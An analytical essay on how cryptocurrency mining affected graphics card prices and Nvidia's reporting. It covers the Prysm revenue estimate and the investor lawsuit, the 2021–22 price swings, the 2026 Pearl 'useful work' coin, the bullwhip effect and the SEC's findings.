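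The count of 16.9 million cards is unreliable because it assumes every card was a GTX 1060, and many miners had faster cards. This assumption affects the revenue estimate less because faster cards also cost more, so Prysm would have found fewer sales at a higher price. The investors argued that using the GTX 1060 kept the revenue estimate low because that card was the cheapest per unit of hash rate.

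Other choices probably pushed the estimate up. Prysm did not subtract ASICs, although Ethereum ASICs went on sale in 2018. It got the $150 by removing a 33% retail markup from the $200 list price of the cheapest GTX 1060. But Nvidia usually sells board makers only the GPU, so its revenue per card may have been well under $150. On the other hand, the more popular version of the card listed at $250.

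Because the $602 million is fixed, any error in the total has a larger percentage effect on what remains. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Assumption | Total mining revenue | Gaming cards sold to miners |
|---|---|---|
| Prysm's published estimate | $1,728 million | $1,126 million |
| ASICs supplied 10% of the added hash rate | $1,555 million | $953 million |
| Nvidia's share was 60% | $1,503 million | $901 million |
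| Nvidia earned $100 a card | $1,152 million | $550 million |

Prysm's total would have to be almost three times too high for miners to have bought no gaming cards. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that Nvidia sold many gaming cards to miners, but weak evidence that those sales were close to $1.126 billion.

In January 2019, RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank with no connection to the lawsuit, published an estimate that put Nvidia's mining revenue at $1.95 billion over 18 months, $1.35 billion more than Nvidia had reported. Prysm's estimate covered 15 months. Fletcher, writing for the appeals court majority, scaled RBC's $1.35 billion down to 15 months and got $1.125 billion, within $1 million of Prysm's figure.

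That match is weaker than it looks, because the scaling assumes that miners spent evenly over time. RBC's three extra months were February to April 2017, before most of Ether's rise. If miners bought little then, RBC's figure for Prysm's period would be nearer $1.35 billion.

The two estimates also differ in the number of cards. RBC assumed that Nvidia earned $220 a card and had 75% of the market. If RBC otherwise calculated revenue as Prysm did, its total implies that miners bought 11.8 million cards of all brands in 18 months, compared with Prysm's 16.9 million in 15 months. The revenue figures are close partly because Prysm estimated more cards but used a lower price for each. The estimates also weren't fully independent, since both used the same three coins and Prysm cited RBC's market share to support its own.

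The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, let the case proceed in 2023 by two votes to one. The judges didn't decide whether Prysm's figure was correct, because at that stage a court takes plausible, properly pleaded allegations as true. However, American securities law requires investors to support a fraud claim with unusually specific facts.

Fletcher gave five reasons for accepting the estimate. Prysm's economists were qualified, they had explained their method and data, and RBC had reached a similar result. Former Nvidia employees described miners ordering 50,000 or 100,000 gaming cards at a time, and Nvidia's sales had dropped when the mining boom ended. He concluded that these reasons together made it sufficiently likely that miners accounted for "a very substantial part" of Nvidia's revenue.

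The employees' accounts support that general conclusion better than they support Prysm's number. One employee told the investors that Nvidia's usage data showed more than 60% of GeForce sales going to miners. Prysm estimated $229 million for August to October 2017, about 15% of the $1.56 billion Nvidia earned from gaming that quarter. If the employee was right, Prysm's figure was much too low.

Sanchez, who dissented, objected that Prysm hadn't used any internal Nvidia sales records or interviewed anyone who worked there. He was particularly critical of the 69% market share, which came from Peddie's firm and covered only two quarters of 2017. The firm's model is proprietary, so nobody could check the figure. In the investors' first complaint, Prysm had assumed that Nvidia's share of the mining market was the same as its share of the gaming market. After a lower court criticised this, the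 investors cited Peddie's figure instead, but Prysm's revenue estimate didn't change. Sanchez also argued that RBC couldn't corroborate Prysm because the complaint didn't explain RBC's assumptions either.

The judges also disagreed about a September 2017 internal Nvidia study of Chinese miners. According to the investors, it showed that miners in China bought 800,000 gaming cards between May and July. At $150 each, those cards brought in $120 million, or 60% of the $199 million Prysm estimated worldwide for the same quarter. Chinese mining pools accounted for 40% of Ethereum mining, according to the study, so Prysm's estimate looks reasonable and perhaps low.

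Sanchez focused on the trend within those months. Nvidia had launched its mining-only cards in May, and by July they made up 73% of its sales to Chinese miners. He argued that this supported Nvidia's public statements that the new cards were meeting most of the demand. Fletcher replied that one month in one country couldn't establish a worldwide pattern.

Prysm's own quarterly figures put mining-only cards at 14% of Nvidia's mining revenue between November 2017 and January 2018 and 79% in the following three months, so they don't settle the dispute for either side. These shares are rough, because a card sold in one quarter may not have started mining until the next.

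When Nvidia appealed to the Supreme Court, the US government sided with the investors and called the Prysm report detailed (Barash, 2024, *Nvidia Investors Backed by US in Supreme Court Crypto Sales Case*). The Digital Chamber (2024), a cryptocurrency trade group, backed Nvidia and said the estimate relied on unsupported assumptions about the industry. The justices dismissed the appeal without addressing either view (*NVIDIA Corporation v. E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB*, 2024). On 24 November 2026 the investors asked the trial court to approve a $290 million settlement, according to their lawyers, BLB&G (*In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*). If the court approves it, no court will rule on whether the $1.126 billion estimate was right.

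## Separating mining from other causes of high prices

Counting the cards that miners bought doesn't show how much miners raised prices, because other things were pushing prices up at the same time. Between late 2020 and early 2022, people stuck at home were also buying cards, chip factories were running at full capacity, parts and shipping cost more, and speculators were buying cards to resell.

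These causes interact, so the price rise can't be divided neatly among them. Suppose factories make 100 cards a week and, at list price, 90 gamers and 40 miners want one. Thirty buyers go without, so the price rises. The shortage would disappear if the miners left or if the factories made 130 cards. Each cause therefore explains the whole shortage, and the shares add up to 200%. It makes more sense to ask what cards would have cost without one cause if the others had stayed the same.

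### Blaming miners and blaming supply

The best evidence that miners raised card prices is that prices followed mining income. In February 2021, most cards on eBay would have paid for themselves through mining in roughly the same number of days, whatever their age or gaming performance. A rise in Ether's price makes a card more valuable to a miner but not to a gamer, so a miner could treat $1,661 for an RTX 3080 as an investment. Wilson's regressions on resale prices also support this explanation for at least two models.

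Because factories couldn't quickly make many more cards, prices had to rise until enough gamers decided not to buy. The size of the increase depends on gamers' price elasticity, the percentage by which they cut their purchases when the price rises 1%. If miners buy a share s of the cards and the elasticity is e, the price is multiplied by (1 − s)^(−1/e).

| Miners' share of cards | Price rise if gamers' elasticity is 0.5 | Elasticity needed for the price to double |
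|---|---|---|
| 6% (Peddie's count, as a share of all desktop cards) | 13% | 0.09 |
| 19% (Bitpro's count, same basis) | 52% | 0.30 |
| 25% (Peddie, high-end and midrange cards only) | 78% | 0.42 |

The 0.5 is just an illustration, but miners alone could have doubled prices only if gamers were fairly insensitive to price, or almost indifferent to it if the lowest count is right. That seems unlikely for a purchase people can put off for a year.

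The case for blaming supply begins with events that had nothing to do with Ethereum. The RTX 3080 sold out as soon as it launched in September 2020, when Ether was below $400, about a tenth of what it reached the following May. Sony's PlayStation 5, which is no use to miners, also resold for about twice its list price that winter, and carmakers stopped production lines because they couldn't get chips. A 25% US tariff on graphics cards made in China took effect in January 2021.

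These facts show that cards would have been scarce without miners, but not that they would have become as expensive as they did in the spring of 2021, after Ether had risen tenfold. The effect of speculators on prices is harder to determine. They didn't use the cards themselves, so while stock was selling quickly, they mostly collected a markup that other buyers were already willing to pay.

### What happened when coin prices fell

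A fall in coin prices reduces miners' demand without building any factories, so it works as a rough experiment. Ether fell sharply twice, in May and June 2021 and again in the first half of 2022. (The Ether prices here are approximate.)

| Date | Ether | Card prices |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2021 | $4,000 | German shops ask about three times list price for Nvidia's newest cards |
| July 2021 | $2,000 | RTX 3080 about 25% cheaper than in May |
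| End of April 2022 | $2,800 | German shops within about a fifth of list price |
| End of June 2022 | $1,100 | New Nvidia cards close to list price |
| August 2022 | $1,700 | RTX 3080 60% cheaper than a year earlier |

The 2021 fall is the cleaner test because it was quick. Harper's figures show that mining income per unit of hash rate fell 47% between May and June, and that the 3080's price fell about 25% by the end of July. Chip production could not have changed much in that time. If a card's price is its expected mining income plus a fixed resale value, and only the income changed, then mining income made up about 53% (25 ÷ 47) of the 3080's price in May.

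That estimate is rough. If buyers expected Ether to recover, their offers for cards would have fallen by less than mining income did, and the true share would be higher. But China was shutting down its mining farms at the time, and some of those farms sold their cards, which would have lowered prices even if nobody had changed their mind about mining.

The cause of the 2022 price fall is harder to identify. New cards had lost most of their premium by the end of April, before the worst of the coin crash, but mining income had also collapsed by then, so the timing is not clear evidence that better supply lowered prices. Kiffer and colleagues put Ethereum's hash rate on 7 September 2022 at 874 trillion attempts a second, 18.6% below a peak a few months earlier, so the peak was about 1,074 trillion. At the peak hash rate and April's Ether price, a 3080 earned about $3.45 a day, compared with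 perhaps $9.65 in September 2021.

The same figures also suggest that increased supply helped lower prices. The hash rate grew by about 44% between November 2021 and its peak, so miners were still adding capacity while cards got cheaper. If prices had fallen only because miners were retreating, the fleet should have stopped growing first. More cards were probably reaching shops. The US government also lifted the tariff on graphics cards in March 2022, a month or two before the crash. Some of the extra hash rate came from ASICs and from cards whose owners had removed their mining limits, so the 44% growth overstates how many cards miners bought.

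### Why the Merge moved prices before it happened

The Merge ended Ethereum mining on a known day, but it is a weaker test of mining's effect on prices than this suggests, because buyers could see it coming. At the beginning of September 2022, with Ether around $1,600, a 3080 earned about $2.42 a day, or $1.65 after electricity, so two more weeks of mining were worth $23. Applying Harper's 60% fall to the previous summer's average of $1,661 gives a card price of about $660, so only 3% or 4% of the price could still have depended on Ethereum.

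Resale values in the Kiffer data fell in the run-up to the Merge, as one would expect if buyers were anticipating it. A small price drop on the day itself, 15 September, therefore wouldn't mean that mining had never affected prices.

Prices could still fall after the Merge if miners sold their cards. At most 88% of Ethereum's hash rate left GPU mining in the following months. That equals the output of 7.9 million RTX 3080s, or nearly 18 million cards if the average card was as slow as the mixed fleet in the previous section. The industry had been shipping about 12.3 million desktop cards a quarter. Some owners kept their cards or rented them out, but selling even part of that stock could have pushed used prices down. Nvidia also announced its next generation of cards on 20 September, five days after the Merge, which made the old ones less attractive regardless of who was selling them.

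After the Merge, the price included almost no Ethereum income and was close to the $699 list price. Mining and the temporary shortage together caused the extra $960 or so that people had paid in the summer of 2021. The 2021 crash suggests that mining accounted for a large part of that extra, perhaps half of the whole price at the peak, though I would not trust a more exact figure.

### What Pearl pays miners to do

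The cryptocurrency Pearl was a new test case in 2026. Its developers market its matrix multiplications as "proof of useful work". Together AI, which rents out AI computing, announced a partnership with Pearl in May and said that GPUs could now produce coins while doing AI work "at no additional cost".

A Pearl miner takes two large grids of whole numbers between −64 and 64 and hashes them, which commits the miner to those numbers. The software uses the hash to generate noise, adds it to both grids and multiplies the grids together. The noise stops miners from choosing grids that are easy to multiply, such as grids full of zeros. During the multiplication, the software hashes pieces of the result, and the miner wins if one of those hashes falls below a target.

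Other computers then check that the numbers are in the permitted range, that they match the commitment, that redoing a piece of the multiplication gives the same answer, and that the hash is low enough. These checks don't show where the numbers came from, so they could be random or the weights of a chatbot answering a paying customer. Pearl's own reference program fills the grids with random numbers.

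Basu confirmed this by writing a miner that did no AI work. All 20 of its random-number proofs passed the check on a local machine at reduced difficulty, and a mining pool later accepted 44 pieces of work from it. Forty-one of those came from an AMD chip, so the available software, not the puzzle, had limited mining to Nvidia hardware.

A stricter check could look at how the numbers are distributed. AI weights cluster around zero, while the miners' random numbers are spread evenly. Of the miners' numbers, 22% were above 50 or below −50, compared with 0.8% of simulated AI weights. However, a miner could get much the same clustering by drawing random numbers from a bell curve, with almost no extra computation. Basu estimates that doing real AI work would slow mining by 10–30%, which gives miners a reason to avoid it.

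Basu's claim that the network produced "zero useful AI computation" goes further than the evidence. It rests mainly on a text search of one popular mining program, which found no trace of AI software, and on how little memory the program used while running. Basu also looked at 8,012 machines in a pool with about 21% of the network's hash rate. This evidence makes it very likely that most of the work was useless, but it doesn't rule out useful work in the other 79%. Philpot describes Together AI's discounted chatbot service as real AI work that also earns coins, but Basu says Together's GPUs do the AI work separately from the mining network and coin revenue pays for the discount.

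### How much Pearl raised GPU rents

Basu estimated that the network made 24 billion billion attempts a second at the end of May, equivalent to about 320,000 RTX 3090s making 75 trillion attempts a second each. Machines in the pool averaged nearly twice that speed, based on the midpoint of each speed range Basu reports. If the whole network resembled the pool, it had closer to 160,000 machines.

Many miners rented their GPUs, so Basu looked at vast.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out machines by the hour. The share of budget GPUs in use rose from 57% to 94%, and their rents rose by 38%. AI companies were also renting more GPUs at the time, so some of that increase would have happened anyway.

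To remove it, Basu used a difference-in-differences, which compares a group affected by an event with a similar group that wasn't. Rents for data-center GPUs such as the H100 rose 15% over the same period. If budget rents would otherwise have risen by the same percentage, then:

rise due to Pearl = 38% − 15% = 23 percentage points

A 23% rise in rent on 2,000 budget machines, rented around the clock at 15 cents an hour, comes to about $600,000 a year. The owners of the machines received the higher rents, so this is not a deadweight loss, or value that nobody receives, as Basu calls it. The waste was the electricity and the AI work the GPUs could have done instead. The annual figure also assumes that a rise measured over a few weeks lasts all year.

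Timing is the best argument for a link. For six months, the RTX 3090 had rented for about 15 cents an hour. On 15 May a group called AlphaMine publicly released its mining program, and within days more than 95% of the 3090s on vast.ai were in use. But the 23 points depend on several less certain things.

The method assumes that budget and data-center rents would have moved in parallel without Pearl, as Uko also notes. Six months of flat rents for one budget card don't show that the two groups usually moved together. Basu also says that use of the 3090 rose from 57% to 77% after Pearl launched in March, but Philpot dates the launch to 27 April. If Philpot's date is right and use began to climb in March, other customers were already using those cards before Pearl launched.

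Miners also used data-center GPUs, the comparison group. Philpot reports that Pearl's official pool accepted only H100s and H200s. In Basu's sample, GPUs of that class and above were under 4% of the machines but supplied about 15% of the hash rate. If mining raised their rents, subtracting their 15% rent increase removes some of Pearl's own effect, and the 23-point estimate is too low.

Basu estimates that mining took up 740 budget units on vast.ai, or 0.2% of the 320,000 total, so nearly all the mining happened elsewhere. The rents show how Pearl affected one small marketplace that hobbyists and researchers use heavily, not how it affected GPU prices in general.

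**The choice of figure.** Basu reports several different increases for budget cards, and the answer changes with each:

| Measure of the rise in budget rents | Rise | After subtracting 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Basu's budget average | 38% | 23 points |
| Plain average of the four budget cards listed | 48% | 33 points |
| RTX 3090, in the table of rents | 31% | 16 points |
| RTX 3090, in the text, two weeks from 15 May | 90% | 75 points |

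Different dates or ways of averaging may explain some of this, but the paper doesn't reconcile the figures. Pearl very probably raised rents on vast.ai in late May, but the rise could easily be half or twice Basu's 23 points.

### Finding the break-even price

Basu also calculated how much a coin had to be worth for someone to rent a GPU and mine without losing money:

break-even coin price = hourly rent ÷ coins earned per hour

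An RTX 3090 cost 20 cents an hour and earned 0.26 Pearl coins in that time, so the break-even price was 77 cents a coin. Pearl was trading at 76 cents, so the miner lost about 1%.

Figures for 3 June from the pool operator Kryptex (2026) make mining look less profitable than Basu's do. The network had grown to 26.72 billion billion attempts a second and was issuing about 1.69 million coins a day, where Basu had assumed 2.14 million. A 3090 making 75 trillion attempts a second therefore earned 0.197 coins an hour. Miners renting one at 20 cents an hour needed a coin price of $1.01 to break even, and they lost about a quarter of what they spent.

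Basu's mining trial did even worse. Renting several 3090s for about eight hours cost $5.70 and earned 1.2477 coins. At 76 cents each, the coins were worth 95 cents, for a loss of $4.75. The paper reports a loss of $5.44, which is right only if a coin was worth 21 cents. That price may have come from an earlier draft, or from an unrelated coin that Philpot warns has the same ticker, PRL.

The number of coins doesn't fit either. At rents of 17 to 28 cents an hour, $5.70 buys 20 to 34 hours of mining, which by the break-even formula should have earned five to nine coins. Delayed pool payouts might explain the gap. These errors don't affect the rent data, which came from vast.ai, but they are a reason for caution about the paper's profit claims.

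### Pearl from June to December 2026

Pearl's price was $2.05 on 23 October, down from a record of $2.46, according to InsideBitcoins' *Pearl Price, Chart & Market Cap*. EconoTimes' *Pearl Leads Listed Crypto Gainers With an 8.45% Rise to $1.79* (2026) gives $1.79 on 7 November and $1.71 a day later. The price then fell to about $1.55.

These prices come from a thin market. On the busiest exchange listed in CoinGecko's *Pearl*, a sale of about $36,000 could lower the price by 2%. Miners were receiving a total of about $1.5 million in new coins a day, so they couldn't all have sold at the quoted price.

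Two snapshots from a mining-profit website show how miners' income changed. The earlier one, *Pearl Mining Hardware*, is probably from mid-June, judging by the block count. The later one, *PearlHash*, is from about mid-November. Both assume electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | Mid-June | Mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl price | $0.56 | $1.54 |
| Network hash rate (billion billion attempts a second) | 29.1 | 83.7 |
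| RTX 4090, profit per day from mining | $4.08 | $2.80 |
| RTX 4090, income per day rented out for AI | $5.61 | $7.82 |
| RTX 5090, profit per day from mining | $5.71 | $3.94 |
| RTX 5090, income per day rented out for AI | $12.39 | $10.70 |

The coin's price almost tripled, but mining became less profitable because the network grew even faster. It's unclear how many GPUs that growth represents. At June's rate of 75 trillion attempts per card, the November network was equivalent to 1.1 million RTX 3090s. But 方 (2026) reported in *Pearl 區塊鏈整合 AI 推論 挖礦獎勵透過 PoUW 模式提供算力* that Pearl's developers announced a new number format on 14 September and expected it to roughly double the speed of compatible cards. If every card's speed had doubled, about 560,000 would have produced the same hash rate.

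By November, each of these cards earned more when rented to AI customers than when mining Pearl. A 4090 earned 2.8 times as much. Anyone renting a 3090 at 20 cents an hour to mine would have spent $4.80 a day to earn about $1.26. Renting GPUs to mine, which had set off the May rush, was no longer profitable at that rate, so most of the remaining miners presumably owned their GPUs or had very cheap access to them.

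Mining could still be profitable for an owner whose card would otherwise sit idle between customers. Philpot quotes a GPU salesman at Luxor who thought Pearl was best suited to GPUs that lack the fast networking needed to train large AI models. Mining on these GPUs raises demand for hardware that AI companies don't much want and has little effect on the price of the hardware they prefer.

Coin prices fell again at the start of December. CoinMarketCap's *Latest Perle (PRL) Price Analysis* (2026), an automated page about a coin unrelated to Pearl, reported that Bitcoin fell almost 13% in a day on 3 December. If Pearl fell by the same amount and its network didn't shrink, a 4090 would earn about $2.30 a day from mining, and AI rental would out-earn mining by even more.

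### Why graphics cards were scarce in 2026

Graphics cards were also scarce in shops in 2026, mainly because memory chips were in short supply. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply of these chips, for both graphics cards and AI data centers, so makers of gaming cards have to compete with AI companies for supplies.

Nvidia's RTX 3060 12 GB, a 2021 model, went back on sale in July. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's RTX 3060 12 GB Graphics Card Comeback*, linked its return to the memory crisis. The 3060 uses an older type of memory than Nvidia's current cards, which may have made it easier to supply. Its return alone doesn't rule out mining as a cause of high prices, because Nvidia also revived old models during the 2021 boom.

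Payback times make miners an unlikely cause of high prices. At November's mining profit, an RTX 5090 bought at its $1,999 list price would take 507 days to pay for itself, and longer at a higher shop price. In February 2021, most cards took 111 to 150 days, even at inflated prices. For a few weeks in May 2026, when trackers put the 5090's revenue at $33.80 a day, it would have paid for itself in about two months before electricity costs. But most miners rented cards instead of buying them, and Tom's Hardware judged a repeat of the old retail shortages unlikely.

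Memory costs also affect prices differently from mining. If memory goes up by $5 a gigabyte, an 8 GB card costs $40 more to make and a 16 GB card costs $80 more. Nvidia sells the RTX 5060 Ti in both sizes with the same GPU. Pearl's mining program used less than 4 GB, so the two versions should earn a miner about the same. Demand from miners would therefore raise both prices by a similar amount, while higher memory costs would widen the gap between them. But AI buyers also prefer more memory, so a wider gap wouldn't show whether the cause was a memory shortage or AI demand for the cards themselves.

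PCs also need memory chips, so the shortage could distort estimates made with Peddie's attach-rate method. If it cut PC shipments by 10% and graphics card shipments stayed level, the method would attribute 10% of all cards to miners, even if they had bought none.

### Attributing a price rise

1. **Fix what is being measured.** Choose a model, a market and two dates, and keep new, used and rental prices apart. Compare prices with the list price as well as with the previous month, in case the previous month was already inflated.
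2. **Work out what a miner could afford.** Add the mining income a buyer could reasonably expect, after electricity, to the likely resale value. If the total is well below the market price, miners aren't setting that price. If it is above, they might be.
3. **Compare models.** Mining raises prices in line with hash rate. A memory shortage raises them in line with gigabytes. Gamers pay for speed in games.
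4. **Compare prices with quantities.** If the price and the number of cards sold rise together, demand has probably grown. If the price rises while shipments fall, supply is the likelier cause. For miners' purchases, check the network's hash rate too, allowing for ASICs and software that makes existing cards faster.
5. **Look for an event that affected only miners.** A sudden coin crash is better than a change announced a year ahead. Compare cards that miners wanted with cards they didn't, and check that the two groups had been moving together beforehand.
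6. **Recalculate with other reasonable inputs and give a range.** State it as the price difference if miners had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. Don't add it to a similar estimate for supply, because the two may count the same dollars.

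## Reading sales figures and orders during a mining boom

A chip designer orders chips from a foundry months before it sells them, so it has to forecast demand. Its most recent evidence is the orders coming in. During a mining boom, some of those orders trace back to gamers, who will probably want cards next year too, and others to miners, who stop adding cards once the coin price stops rising. If the designer plans as though all the orders will continue, it ends up with chips it can't sell.

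### Why orders swing more than sales

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) explained in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* why this mistake grows as it moves up a supply chain. Each company sees its immediate customer's orders, which tend to vary more than that customer's own sales. The swings get larger with each step away from the final buyer. This is called the bullwhip effect, because a small flick of the handle moves the far end of a whip a long way.

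Take a chain of three companies: a retailer, a board maker and a chip designer. The retailer and the board maker each like to keep one month's sales in stock, and each assumes that next month will be like this one. Their monthly orders are therefore:

order = this month's sales + (this month's sales − last month's sales)

The part in brackets adjusts the stock to its new level. Gamers buy 1,000 cards every month. Miners buy another 200 a month in months 2 to 4, then stop.

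| Month | Cards sold to gamers and miners | Retailer's order to the board maker | Board maker's order to the chip designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 800 | 400 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

A 20% rise in card sales becomes an 80% rise in chip orders. When the miners leave, card sales fall by 17% and chip orders fall by 67%. Over months 2 to 6, the designer still sells 5,600 chips, the same as the number of cards that reached final buyers. But if chips take three months to make and the designer treats month 2's orders as a forecast, it will have 1,800 chips made for month 5, when the board maker will want only 400.

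Miners can make the fall steeper by selling their cards. Suppose gamers buy 300 used cards in month 5 and only 700 new ones. The retailer then orders 200 cards. The board maker orders no chips and still has 800 more cards than it wants.

*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* describes another way shortages distort orders, called shortage gaming. When a manufacturer rations a scarce product, customers exaggerate their orders to get a bigger share. Suppose ten retailers could each sell 150 cards, but the supplier has only 1,000 and fills two-thirds of every order. A retailer who expects this orders 225 cards in the hope of getting 150. If all ten do so, total orders rise from 1,500 to 2,250 with no extra customers, and each retailer still gets 100 cards. Once supply catches up, the retailers cancel their orders for the extra 750 cards or are left with cards they can't sell.

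*Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* tested the idea on 1,370 days of records on 3,251 products from one supplier and 73 stores. When the supplier ran short, stores rushed to build up their own stocks, which increased the measured bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%. Shortage gaming was therefore a fairly small cause of the swings there. It may matter more for graphics cards, because card shortages have lasted for months and a hoarded card could sell for double its list price.

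### AMD's boom and bust in 2013–14

AMD went through this before Nvidia, in an episode that Nvidia's investors describe in their complaint, as summarised by Fletcher and Sanchez. Miners preferred AMD's cards in late 2013 and drove prices to as much as three times their usual level. Bitcoin then lost more than 70% of its value within five months of the peak. Demand for the cards collapsed, and miners sold used ones at steep discounts, in competition with AMD's new cards.

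The investors allege that AMD's revenue suffered as a result. That is probably true of its graphics card revenue, but any drop there doesn't show in AMD's total revenue, which rose by about 4% in 2014 because the company was also selling chips for new game consoles.

Analysts remembered the episode. When coin prices rose sharply again in 2017, they asked Nvidia about mining on every earnings call, according to the complaint.

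### One source of demand, two lines in the accounts

Nvidia launched its first mining-only cards in May 2017 and booked them under "OEM", a small segment that mostly held cheap chips for devices such as tablets. It booked GeForce cards under gaming, whoever bought them. This was a reasonable rule for a company that couldn't tell which gaming cards went to miners. But it meant that OEM revenue visibly rose and fell with mining, while the far larger gaming revenue seemed to come from gamers. The investors allege, based on the Prysm estimate, that almost two-thirds of Nvidia's mining revenue was booked under gaming.

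*Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out what Nvidia's executives told analysts at the time. The order also cites Nvidia's expert for the highest share of gaming revenue that any analyst attributed to mining in each quarter. Many analysts' estimates were much lower.

| Quarter | Revenue from mining-only cards | Executives on miners buying gaming cards | Highest analyst estimate |
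|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2017 | About $150 million | Small miners buy them "here and there" | 12.6% |
| Aug–Oct 2017 | About $70 million | A portion of demand, "difficult to quantify" | 19.2% |
| Nov 2017–Jan 2018 | About $93 million, together with May–July 2018 | Some, and mining is a larger share of revenue than last quarter | 25.3% |
| Feb–Apr 2018 | $289 million | Miners bought "a lot of our GPUs" | 20.7% |
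| May–July 2018 | See above | "Very little" | 15.8% |

(The $93 million is what remains of the $602 million that Nvidia reported for all five quarters.)

In August 2017 Nvidia reported revenue $250 million above its forecast, and a Goldman Sachs analyst asked whether cryptocurrency explained the entire excess. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered that the mining-only cards had brought in about $150 million and served "the large majority" of miners' demand. Lawyers for investors suing Nvidia repeatedly quoted him as saying "the vast majority", until Judge Haywood Gilliam told them to stop because Huang had started to say that but corrected himself.

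Over the following months, the executives gave different impressions of how much mining mattered. On 8 February 2018 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that mining demand had exceeded expectations and that gaming cards had met some of it. A day later *Barron's* reported Huang as saying that mining was a real part of the business but "small, overall". That description was fair by the lower analyst estimates, but by the highest, miners' purchases of gaming cards brought in at least an eighth of the company's revenue that winter, which few investors would call small.

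Kress made her most specific claim in May 2018, when she said that mining-only cards had met most of the mining demand in the latest quarter. Gilliam found that Nvidia's internal estimates, which are redacted in the public version of his order, supported her. By Nvidia's estimates, gaming cards sold to miners must therefore have brought in less than $289 million, or under 17% of that quarter's $1.72 billion in gaming revenue.

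### How the shortage became a glut

In February 2018, Kress said that mining had left the sales channel with fewer gaming cards than usual. In late March, two months after the price of ether peaked, Huang told TechCrunch that Nvidia needed to "build a whole lot more".

By 16 August Nvidia was forecasting no further revenue from mining. Its inventory had grown 37% in one quarter, from $797 million to $1.09 billion. The investors allege that this was gaming cards made for miners who were no longer buying. But the figure covers only Nvidia's own stock, not the cards held by board makers, distributors and shops. Nvidia said it was preparing to launch its Turing generation of GPUs, and analysts also pointed to growing stocks of data-center GPUs. When one analyst asked about excess cards in the channel, Huang said, "We are the masters at managing our channel." Nvidia's share price fell 4.9%.

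On 15 November, Nvidia said that cards in the channel had taken longer to sell than it expected, and it forecast revenue of $2.7 billion for the next quarter, 7% less than a year earlier. It planned to ship almost no mid-range GPUs of the previous generation, Pascal, while the channel sold its existing stock, much as the board maker in the example stops ordering chips.

Huang called this a "crypto hangover". By Nvidia's account, some sellers had kept prices high in the hope of another mining boom, while gamers waited for prices to drop or for cheaper Turing cards. Both groups were acting sensibly, but together their decisions left old cards unsold.

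According to the complaint, the glut cost Nvidia $600 million in lost revenue over at least 12 weeks. With that revenue, the quarter's forecast would have been about 14% above the previous year's revenue instead of 7% below it. Nvidia also took a $57 million charge for older chips and components, less than a tenth as much. Looking only at write-downs would have missed most of the damage, because a glut hurts a chip designer mainly through the sales it can't make until distributors and retailers sell their excess stock.

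Nvidia's shares fell 28.5% over two trading days, from $202.39 to $144.70. The company had at least 595 million shares, so it lost about $34 billion in market value, more than 50 times the lost revenue. Most technology shares were falling that week, but a drop of that size suggests investors had also changed their minds about how fast the gaming business was really growing.

### What the SEC found

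The SEC settled its own case against Nvidia in May 2022. Its *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) concerns the two quarters from May to October 2017, when Nvidia's gaming revenue was 52% and 25% higher than a year earlier. Sales staff, particularly in China, had reported that miners were behind much of the new demand. Other employees' rough estimates also indicated that mining was a significant factor in the growth.

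In its quarterly reports for the period, Nvidia named mining as a significant part of OEM sales but left it out of its account of gaming revenue. The SEC found that this gave readers the false impression that mining had little effect on gaming revenue. Executives had told analysts that miners were buying some gaming cards, but Nvidia didn't name mining as a significant factor in gaming growth in its quarterly or annual reports until the annual report of 28 February 2018.

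The SEC accepted that Nvidia couldn't track which gaming cards miners bought, but faulted it for not telling investors that mining mattered, which it knew even without a reliable figure. *SEC Enforcement Broadens Its Crypto Focus* (2022), a commentary by the law firm Goodwin, concluded more broadly that even unintentional or indirect ties to cryptocurrency can affect what a company must disclose.

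Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty, about five hours' revenue at its 2018 rate, and neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC also faulted Nvidia for lacking procedures to get such information into its reports. The antifraud provisions the SEC used require only negligence, and it didn't find that anyone intended to deceive investors.

### The investors' lawsuit

The investors had to meet a higher standard, because a private fraud claim of this kind requires proof that executives misled the market knowingly or recklessly. Gilliam dismissed their complaint in March 2020 and an amended version in March 2021. He held that they hadn't connected particular statements to data showing that the speaker knew otherwise. In 2023 the appeals court revived the claims against Nvidia and Huang, but not those against Kress. The case returned to Gilliam after the Supreme Court dismissed Nvidia's appeal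 in December 2024.

On 25 March 2026 Gilliam allowed the case to proceed as a class action for people who bought Nvidia shares between 10 August 2017 and 15 November 2018. At that stage the parties disputed whether the executives' statements had affected the share price. Courts presume that a public misstatement affects the price in an efficient market, so Nvidia had to show that these statements had no effect at all.

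Nvidia's expert found no statistically significant rise in the share price after seven of the nine disputed statements, and argued that the other two repeated what Nvidia had already disclosed. Gilliam found this persuasive but not conclusive, because a false statement can also keep a price from falling. He also agreed that the 4.9% drop in August 2018 did not support the investors' case. Huang had said that day that miners had probably bought "a great deal" of gaming cards at retail, but he had already told the market in May that they had bought "a lot".

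The November drop was harder for Nvidia to explain away. Analysts at Morgan Stanley and Macquarie wrote that the shortfall implied more mining demand in earlier quarters than they had been led to believe. Shortly before the announcement, Nvidia's head of investor relations had also told Huang in an email that one reason the market wasn't expecting a worse result was the company's comments "ring-fencing the crypto impact in OEM". Gilliam concluded that Nvidia had not proved there was no effect.

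He did not decide whether the statements were false, and he was openly sceptical about one of the claims. An internal presentation from August 2018 projected that about a third of the excess weeks of stock would clear by the end of the quarter, which suggests Nvidia's managers believed the channel was under control when Huang said it was.

Nvidia argued that it had told investors from the first call that some miners bought GeForce cards, had said repeatedly that it couldn't quantify those purchases, and had warned in its filings that it might build up inventory for demand that never came. This is a good answer to the charge that Nvidia hid the purchases, but a weaker one to the charge that it understated them, because executives who couldn't measure the purchases had little basis for calling them small.

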